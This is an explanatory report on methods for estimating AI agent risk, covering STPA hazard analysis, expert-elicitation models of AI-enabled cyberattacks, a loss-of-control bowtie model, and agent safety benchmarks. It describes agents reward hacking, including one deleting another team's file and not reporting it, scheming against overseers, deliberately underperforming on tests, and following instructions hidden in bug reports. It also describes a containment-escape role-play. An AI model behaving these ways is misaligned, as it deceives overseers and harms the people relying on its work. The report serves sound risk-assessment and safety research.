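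It also prompts analysts to ask what else depends on the old information. If the backup system still lists the database as a test copy, it may not be backing it up at all. In the company's figures, mistaken approvals followed by a backup failure cause 0.11 losses a year. If one in ten mistaken approvals came from an out-of-date label that had also stopped the backups, there would be about 0.64 losses a year.

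### Applying STPA to AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One system used linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Another used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third was a type of image generator that artists use for storyboards.

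Rismani carried out all three analyses. For the sepsis system, she met with the developers once and then relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin system, she met with two researchers every month for eight months. Only the storyboard study had formal participants. Eight people gave interviews and 15 attended a workshop.

Rismani and colleagues applied the four steps to all three systems, but had to adapt them. They added losses such as privacy and creativity to the usual injuries and damage. They also found that an AI component's place in the control structure can change. For example, a sepsis alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. Some of the causes they found were gaps between teams, such as developers having no way to report problems to the people who collected their training data. Others arose because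 retraining or new uses had changed what a system could do and the safeguards weren't updated to match.

None of the three systems was an agent in the sense used here, although the insulin system acted without a person's approval. Nobody repeated the analyses independently, so the study can't show how much the results depended on the analyst. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the outcome, and suggest having several people analyse a system and compare their lists.

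Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an agent that helps with research at a hypothetical AI company and has access to confidential code. The loss is a leak of that code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) for this setting. Mylius took one hazard from a list of 18, identified several unsafe control actions for each control action, and traced four of these unsafe actions to their causes.

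Some of these causes were technical, such as a bug in a safeguard or the lack of a check that it had worked. Others involved people and organizations. For example, staff might detect a problem but delay shutting the agent down because of a deadline, or the security team might lack the authority to insist. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal these organizational weaknesses.

Mylius contrasts this procedure with the published safety frameworks of AI companies, which mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but don't describe a systematic way of finding hazards. The analysis made explicit several factors that the safety case had left out, but that safety case was a sketch and was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found the missing factors. No experts held a workshop on the same system, so it's unclear how many they would have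 found. Mylius recommends that companies run a pilot and record its cost, the number of new scenarios found and how serious they are.

Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the work, because STPA divides the analysis into small steps that people can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models in this way. It identifies hazards including an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. These weaknesses are in the software around the model, so a better model wouldn't remove them.

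### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Leveson and Thomas report that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, including fault trees, event trees, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail and follows the consequences forward. In every evaluation, they say, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They refer readers to workshop presentations for details and don't give the study designs or the number of hazards found.

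Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on image generators. They concluded that STPA was more structured and picked up hazards arising from the context, such as how a company organizes its development work. Their summary doesn't include counts either.

*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) gives more detail about two military projects, though Leveson describes the evidence as anecdotal. In both, her group compared its STPA results with the official risk assessment. The assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware had backups and the software developers had followed a rigorous process. Using STPA, the group found realistic ways that this loss, and every other failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable, could happen. It also found scenarios in which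 nothing failed, and others in which the crew reacted wrongly.

One of these scenarios resembled a real accident in 1994, when American fighters shot down Black Hawk helicopters. The accident involved a loss of communication between the crews and the air controllers. The official assessment didn't cover this combination of conditions. But the accident happened long before either analysis, so finding a similar scenario is weak evidence that STPA can predict accidents.

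The other project, a naval vessel with a computerized positioning system, is better evidence. The operators put the vessel into service on the basis of the official assessment and ignored the STPA results. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the circumstances sound like one of the scenarios STPA had identified. This is still only one case, and she doesn't say how many other scenarios STPA identified.

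A pilot at Google also suggests that the extra hazards can matter in practice. Mylius reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this judgement was made in hindsight and Thomas co-authored the account. Mylius doesn't mention anyone trying another method on the same service.

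The number of hazards found is a poor measure of success. STPA lists an unsafe action even when there are good safeguards against it, so a longer list is partly a result of this rule. A fairer test would have separate teams apply each method to the same system for the same number of hours, then have experts judge how much each finding matters without knowing which method produced it. Until somebody does this, there is good reason to think that STPA finds hazards that a component analysis can miss, but little basis for saying how many or how important they are.

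### The argument over probabilities

Leveson and Thomas leave out probabilities partly because, they argue, a probability of failure makes sense only if failures follow a statistical pattern, and those of software and human decisions don't. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out from the record of similar pumps, but software doesn't wear out. If the requirements omit a case, the program will do the wrong thing whenever that case comes up, and so will a second copy. Leveson says almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, which careful coding doesn't fix.

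She objects to assigning probabilities to human behavior because analysts often just assume that people will respond correctly, as they did for the flight crew in the Black Hawk assessment. She adds that past frequencies describe the system as it was, while its design, users and environment keep changing.

Leveson's argument about software is less convincing for AI agents. A program that always responds the same way to the same input still has a failure rate, because its inputs vary between sessions. Language models also usually choose their outputs partly at random. The company in the example can count destructive commands without settling whether the agent is "stochastic" in Leveson's sense. Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of confidence, which doesn't require a random process. Her point about change is harder to answer, since a new model or different work can make the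 old count a poor predictor of future failures.

The main argument for numerical estimates is that they help people make choices. Touzet and colleagues say that estimates let decision-makers rank scenarios, weigh costs against benefits and see where better evidence would help most. They also warn that people tend to give too much weight to a figure that looks precise, and they don't claim that quantitative methods are more accurate than qualitative ones.

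Without estimates, the company would have the out-of-date summary, the overpowered credential and the early deletion on the same list, with no way to tell which to fix if it could afford only one repair. The list would be even less useful to an insurer, which could refuse to cover the agent until the company had dealt with certain items but couldn't work out a premium.

Leveson accepts that companies need priorities and proposes ranking scenarios by the strength of the available controls instead of by how likely the scenarios are. In her simplest scheme, the best control eliminates the cause through design. Next come controls that reduce the cause through design, then controls that detect the problem and limit the damage, and finally training and procedures. For the out-of-date summary, an automatic check just before deletion would rank well above an instruction telling reviewers to refresh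 the page. The ranking is useful for choosing between remedies for the same problem but less useful for deciding which problem to address first, because a cause with weak controls may hardly ever arise.

Some versions of this approach produce a number. For a NASA study of crewed space missions, Leveson's group scored hundreds of possible designs. Experts rated how severe each hazard was, how well designers could mitigate it and how hard that would be. The group then used weighted averages to combine the ratings into a single measure of residual risk. Yet Leveson has criticised the standard risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood, partly because its ranked categories don't support sophisticated calculations. The same criticism applies to averaging ratings from 1 to 4. The score can put designs in order, but it isn't an expected loss. A 2023 report from VTT, a Finnish research centre,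 also treats setting priorities as an extension to the four basic steps.

Analysts can also use STPA to find scenarios and other methods to estimate how likely they are. Touzet and colleagues list STPA among the techniques for building scenarios, alongside fault trees and event trees, and recommend building scenarios in a form that analysts can quantify. The estimate of 0.64 losses a year was a small example that required both STPA to find the shared label and a count from the logs to show how much the label mattered.

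### Turning the list into rules

A company doesn't need to know how often an unsafe action would happen if it can block the action altogether. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues.

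Doshi and colleagues use a shortened version of STPA, without the control diagram or the four types of unsafe action. They ask what the user and the other attendees value, treat the violation of each value as a possible loss, and write requirements to prevent it. They then turn the requirements into rules precise enough for software to enforce. For example, an email must not contain details that should be kept private from its recipient, and the agent must email everyone invited immediately after changing an event. Separate software would check each action before it happened, so safety wouldn't depend on the agent following the rules on its own. Depending on the rule, the software would block, require or allow the action, or ask the user.

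To test the idea, they modeled the system in Alloy, a language for checking logical designs by computer. The checker quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data when the rules were left out. With the rules included, it checked every sequence up to a fixed length and found no leaks, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify the attendees. This tested only the design. The software to enforce the rules had not yet been built, and the rules depend on private data being labeled correctly.

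The approach also works better for agents with narrow tasks, because it's hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose an agent with a narrow task for this reason, and they accept that strict rules may make an agent less useful. A coding agent has a much wider range of tasks than a calendar agent, but the company could still write rules for the agent's most dangerous commands. For instance, it could block every deletion in a live database unless a recent backup had passed a restore test. The rule would work whatever the agent's reason for issuing the command, provided the list of live databases was up to date.

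## Scenario models filled in by experts

The software company can count destructive commands and test its backups, but for some failure paths it has no incidents to count. If the company lets outsiders file bug reports that the coding agent reads, an attacker could hide an instruction in one, telling the agent to use the credential that bypasses the reviewer to delete the live database. Nobody has tried this at the company, so it can't estimate a rate from its logs. Analysts usually turn to expert elicitation instead, asking specialists for the missing numbers under a set procedure and then combining their answers.

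### From a scenario to a figure

The most detailed version of this approach for AI comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps and illustrates them with cyberattacks by people who use AI. These attacks involve misuse rather than an agent's own mistakes, but an analyst could fill in the coding agent's failure paths in much the same way.

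The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues started from lists that allow 560 combinations. They kept a small number by favoring attacks that have happened before and dropping implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defense targets.

The second step is to break each scenario into factors:

expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

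The probability of success is itself a product, with one factor for each step the attacker must complete, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.

Third, the analyst uses crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate a baseline, which is the risk when attackers have no useful help from AI. To see whether reviewers would catch errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

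The fourth step links the model to something measurable about AI, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The analyst ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five, from easy to hard. In the fifth step, experts say how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), tried this with one benchmark and one factor.

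For each answer, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. They then discuss their reasons and estimate again. This is a variant of the Delphi method, in which panelists revise their estimates after seeing one another's. A model with ten factors and five tasks requires 50 answers from each expert, and one model can take up to a month of part-time work.

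Finally, the analyst turns the answers into probability distributions and combines them. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the low, most likely and high estimates of the cost of losing the company's data are €100,000, €500,000 and €5 million. The mean is about €1.2 million, more than twice the most likely value, because the distribution has a long upper tail. An analyst who multiplied everyone's best guesses would miss this difference.

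A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' estimates. It repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values and records the result. The spread of the results reflects how unsure the experts are and how much they disagree, but the simulation adds no evidence beyond their estimates.

Taking the mean of experts' estimates can give one expert a lot of influence. If five experts estimate the yearly number of successful attacks through bug reports at 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 1, the median is 0.05 but the mean is 0.24, and the last expert accounts for 85% of the mean. A company would want to hear that expert's reasons before spending money based on the mean.

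### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to estimate the effect of AI, nine accepted. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the estimates for the other eight scenarios in the role of five invented experts. One human expert then looked through its answers for implausible values.

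In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The largest proportional increase was in phishing. AI mainly brought in more attackers in some scenarios, while in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. If AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimated damage would be even higher.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline estimates had long upper tails, which raised their means, while the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges. The mean could therefore fall even if nobody expected the typical attack to do less damage. This problem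 illustrates why Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. They disagreed less about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1. In the combined result, the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values, which happens when a minority of very high values pulls it up.

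Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect of people who know that their colleagues disagree. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they were far from the group as when they were close to it. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

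### Can language models stand in for the experts?

On the ransomware scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the factors multiply, these gaps compound. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the expected damage would be 37 times lower. The human experts' actual estimates of the increase in risk were, in places, more than ten times the language model's.

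The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the people did, possibly because one model played all five roles, so their opinions weren't independent. They sometimes expected less harm from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports more favorable results, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the estimates of language-model panels and known benchmark results. In one comparison, a model panel was closer to a human panel than two human panels were to each other. However, a high correlation only shows that the estimates rise and fall with the true values. A panel could have a perfect correlation even if every estimate were ten times too high.

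The reasons for using simulated experts are mostly practical. Few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, and nobody could ask them for thousands of estimates every time a developer releases a new model. But Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk they are meant to measure. They recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight. The ransomware comparison suggests that human reviewers should concentrate on the quantities.

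### What people leave out, and what splitting does

An older problem with elicitation, whoever the experts are, is that people tend to underestimate the causes of failure that a model leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have been higher by the number of failures the first group gave to those three branches, but they were higher by only a small part of it.

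| Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |

Experienced mechanics made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Cars are familiar machines, and most people could have named a flat battery as a cause of failure if asked. There is little reason to expect experts to do better with AI agents, which are newer and can fail in more ways.

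The SaferAI cyber models are built as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. These networks normally include a "leak" term for causes that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while accepting that they haven't included every path. They could ask experts to estimate the leak, but the car experiment suggests that their estimates would be too low.

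How an analyst divides up an event also affects how likely people judge it to be. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that people gave a branch more total weight when it was split in two. In their 1994 paper on support theory, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported a similar effect with causes of death. Students estimated on average that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of 92%. For unnatural causes, splitting raised the total from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of 8%.

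Those were alternative causes, whose probabilities add. Splitting an event into a chain of steps that must all happen can lower the estimate instead. One expert might give the attack through a bug report a 10% chance of success. Another expert with the same evidence might split it into six steps and give each a 60% chance, which sounds high, but the product is under 5%.

Murray and colleagues argue that a narrow step is easier to think about and can be matched to a particular benchmark or safeguard, but that an expert judging a broad step, such as whether a state could break into a network, can allow for routes that a detailed model would omit. They therefore stop splitting a step when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than having the expert consider all the routes together.

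Some studies divide the risk into fewer parts, or don't divide it at all. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* divides it into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. It identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", which spread a worm through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything, and this finding is useful even without a probability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates of the overall risk from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. Asking for the overall risk avoids the problems of dividing it into parts, but gives readers less to check.

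In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about the SaferAI work, a reader objected that a very profitable attack would attract many more attackers, while heavy losses would lead defenders to improve security. One of the modellers agreed, but doubted that asking experts for the total would be better, because they often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

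### How much independence matters

The reader's objection is about correlated factors. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers complete each one half of the time on average. If the steps are independent, about 3% of attacks succeed. But suppose half of the attackers are skilled and complete each step 90% of the time, while the others complete each step 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but about 30% of attacks succeed, nearly ten times as many.

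Murray and colleagues partly avoid this error by asking for the probability of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. In the example, the correct answers would be 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, because anyone who gets past the first step is probably skilled. The method works if the experts make this adjustment. An expert who thinks about each step separately and answers 50% every time will underestimate the overall probability by a factor of about ten.

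The estimates also depend on the benchmark score. This accounts for some of the remaining connection between steps, since an AI system that is good at one step is often good at the others. But if the score is too low, perhaps because the testers didn't bring out the system's full ability or because it deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on it will be too low.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't link the probability of success to the number of attackers. If success rates of 1% and 5% are equally plausible, and would attract 100 and 500 attempts a year respectively, the expected number of successful attacks is 13 a year. Multiplying the average success rate (3%) by the average number of attempts (300) gives only 9.

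The number of correlations to ask experts about grows quickly with the number of factors. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among *n* factors, so five factors have 10 pairwise correlations and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues think that assuming independence is rarely justified, but they warn that the extra parameters may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose. The modeller on LessWrong likewise doubted that copulas would be worth the extra questions to experts.

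This is a good argument against eliciting 45 correlations, but a weaker one for assuming that they are all zero. The analyst can often add the one or two shared causes that matter most. In the five-step example, including attacker skill takes 11 numbers, one for the share of skilled attackers and two for each step. If that is too many, the analyst can report the results for a strong connection and for none.

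### Networks and bands

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives shared causes a larger role. It proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled threat has crossed a threshold at which a government or company should act, for instance by pausing deployment or ordering an audit. The network represents attackers, AI capabilities and defenses as one system, instead of following one attack from start to finish. An analyst can revise this probability when new evidence arrives and see how it changes when a defense improves. The SaferAI models, by contrast, leave out defenders' responses to AI.

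Bayesian networks need more inputs than fault trees. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of them. Like fault trees, standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops.

A third proposal requires much less precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, has assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and consider how each could lead to harm. As Murray and colleagues describe it, assessors then place the likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, and a matrix converts the two into one of ten risk levels. To estimate likelihood, they multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists,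 and that harm follows if they do.

Wide bands are suitable when experts disagree by a factor of ten, and the systematic list makes assessors less likely to forget a whole category of hazard. But bands can hide differences that matter to a deployer. In the company's fault tree, removing the powerful credential's access cut expected losses from 0.71 to 0.11 a year. If one band ran from 0.1 to 1, both figures would fall within it, so the rating wouldn't change and the company would get no credit for the best repair available to it.

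### A published probability of losing control

In a preprint posted in June 2026, modellers used rough inputs to produce a precise estimate. They put the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. Their model is a bowtie, which joins a fault tree for the causes of an event to an event tree for its consequences. It has six threats, each with two or three barriers. For each threat, the modellers multiply a starting probability by the probabilities that the barriers fail, then add the six products.

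One of the threats is an AI system that rapidly improves itself. The model gives it a starting probability of 15% and three barriers, which fail with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 45%, so it contributes 1.6 percentage points. The 60% is the probability that containment fails, where containment means that developers keep the system in an isolated environment. The evidence for this figure includes role-playing games in which a person pretending to be an AI tried to talk another person into letting it out. The modellers note that they inferred the range they used and have no direct quotation for it. Many of the other inputs have similar notes.

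The interval is narrow mainly because the model assumes that all these guesses are independent. In each simulated run, some inputs are high and others low, so the errors largely cancel out. Setting every input to the low end of its range would give about 4%, and setting every input to the high end would give about 30%. In the modellers' own sensitivity test, moving just the six starting probabilities to the ends of their ranges gives 8.2% and 17.9%, both well outside the 90% interval. The errors are likely to be correlated, because an analyst who is too pessimistic about one AI safeguard will probably be too pessimistic about the next.

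The model's result agrees with expert surveys, which the modellers find reassuring. Some agreement was likely, though, because they drew their inputs partly from those surveys and from well-known estimates by the philosophers Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith.

They also misinterpret their severity score. They present 1.85 on a ten-point scale as the expected severity if control is lost, and conclude that measures to limit the damage would usually work. But their formula already multiplies each consequence by the probability of losing control. Without that factor, the weighted scores of the six consequences add up to about 14, which is above the scale's maximum and doesn't suggest that the damage would be limited.

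The diagram may still be useful as a list of threats and barriers. The 12.8% is best read as a summary of what the modellers and their chosen sources already believed.

### Checking the models

The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as an insurer can do for a flood model using records of past floods. No such records exist for catastrophic AI risks, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would create them. The 22 experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues did not settle what standard of validation would be good enough. They also reached no consensus on how often to update a model, but generally thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision.

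They did suggest some partial checks. One is to vary each input and see whether the conclusions hold. This can reveal a fragile model, but a stable model can still be wrong. Another is to build several models with different structures and compare them. Even if two models disagree about the expected damage, they may rank the safeguards in the same order. The ranking could be enough for a company, but not for a regulator with a fixed limit on acceptable risk. Many current models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so their totals are closer to a lower bound.

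Testing parts of a model against experiments is more informative. In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance on a task with a control group's. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such studies begin. They also say that one of their models predicts more ransomware attacks per attacker once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and that security firms should be able to notice the increase. Finding no such increase would count against the model, although changes in AI and in crime happen together and are hard to separate.

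The software company is in a better position because it can test its own agent. It can set up a copy of its system, file a few hundred bug reports containing hidden instructions, and count how often the agent follows them. This would replace the experts' guess for one step with a measured rate. The company would still need someone to estimate how often real attackers are likely to try.

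## Benchmark and red-team failure rates

The software company's test with planted bug reports would be a small benchmark. In red-teaming, people or programs attack an agent and adapt their attacks to its responses. In both cases, the tester divides failures by runs or attempts to get an incident rate in which all the exposure is artificial.

### What the rate measures

Anthropic points out in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when developers call a model safer than its predecessor, they mean it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The builder chooses the scenarios, the agent's tools and the scoring rule, and changing any of them can change the failure rate a lot. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming (an agent secretly working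 against the people overseeing it) from 59% to 3%.

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 34 run in a sandbox, an isolated imitation of a working system, and only one runs on live systems. In 26, the agent has a limited set of tools. Twenty-four don't measure whether the agent does any useful work, so an agent that refused every task would look perfectly safe. Only two weight failures by severity.

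Some researchers argue that more realistic settings produce higher failure rates. In OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools in isolated containers, harmless requests led to unsafe behavior in 50% to 86% of the tasks designed to allow it. In ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. But the two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, so realism may not explain the gap. Comparing the benchmarks with records of real incidents would help settle the question, but Li and colleagues found that nobody had done so.

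### Intervals and repeated attempts

A failure rate from a small number of runs needs an interval around it. Li and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works even when there are few failures or none. If a share p̂ of *n* runs failed, the limits of the 95% interval are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With no failures, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). Fifty clean runs are therefore compatible with any true rate from 0 to 7%. The company's agent issues a destructive command in about 1 in 1,000 sessions. To show that a new model's rate was below that, the company would need about 3,800 runs with no destructive commands.

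The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the company writes 20 scenarios and runs each one 50 times without a failure. If it counts these as 1,000 independent runs, the upper limit is 0.4%. But if the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the company has only 20 observations, and the upper limit is 16%. More repeats would give the company more information about those 20 scenarios, but not about any others.

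In red-teaming, the rate per attempt can look reassuringly low. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the failure rates for a November 2026 contest, which counted each message to a model as an attempt.

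| | Break rate per attempt | At least one break in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest model to break (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| All models together | 2.8% | 25% | 94% |
| Easiest model to break (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 11.4% | 70% | more than 99.9% |

The last two columns assume that attempts are independent, and the contest's figures give reason to doubt this. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent a few hundred would have succeeded, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. Many participants may have given up early, but skill probably also varied widely. If so, the formula overstates the danger from a typical attacker and understates the danger from a skilled one.

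Agents that share their work can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% did when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had passed. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests one agent at a time could therefore badly underestimate the rate for a team, and runs by agents with a shared record are not independent trials.

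### From 0.8% of runs to a rate per session

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026, with a reward-hacking benchmark that gives agents 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The published score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%.

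A company can't conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in 0.8% of its working sessions. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to give agents an opportunity to cheat, and most ordinary sessions may offer no such opportunity. The rate per session is

share of sessions with a tempting situation × probability of cheating in such a situation

Nobody has measured the first factor for the coding agent, so the answer could vary enormously.

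| Model | Cheating in the benchmark | Per million sessions, if 1 in 1,000 is tempting | Per million sessions, if 1 in 10 is tempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 | 800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 41 | 4,100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 | 62,800 |

With GPT-6.2 Astra and 120,000 sessions a year, the software company should expect about one case of cheating a year under the first assumption and 96 under the second. It could narrow the range by reading a random sample of sessions and counting the tempting situations. It would still have to assume that these situations were about as tempting as Gray Swan's. Many cases would also do little harm, since an agent that fakes a test result doesn't usually delete a database.

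Comparing two models is more useful because the unknown share of tempting sessions is the same for both and cancels out. On these figures, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in either column. The exact ratio is uncertain, since even Opus 5.5's interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, though Faisal notes it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

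### Do benchmarks rank models in the same order?

Li and colleagues tested 12 models from early 2026 on four benchmarks to see whether the safest model on one was also the safest on the others.

| Benchmark | Situation | What counts as a failure | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | The user asks for something harmful | The agent carries out the task | 50 |
| AgentDojo | An attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads | The agent does what the attacker wants | 250 |
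| InjecAgent | The same, with different tools and tasks | The same | 50 |
| ODCV-Bench | The agent is under pressure to meet a performance target | The agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to meet it | 78–80 |

Some models changed places dramatically. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
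|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model's ranks add up to the same total. They found W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, so there was no evidence of agreement. Four random rankings have an average W of 0.25. The published scores give a W of about 0.2 if tied models share a rank, also below that average. The calculation uses 11 models because one couldn't complete AgentHarm.

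With so few models, modest agreement between the rankings could easily go undetected. W would have had to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The result therefore doesn't show that the rankings are unrelated, although Li and colleagues call them "essentially unrelated".

The four benchmarks could disagree without any of them being faulty, because they cover three different risks. An agent that refuses harmful requests from its user may still be easy for an outsider to trick. Rankings also varied by risk in Gray Swan's results. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the best seven places for reward hacking, but Google's newest models were among the strongest against hidden instructions. It therefore makes more sense to choose a benchmark for the risk in question than to look for a single safety ranking.

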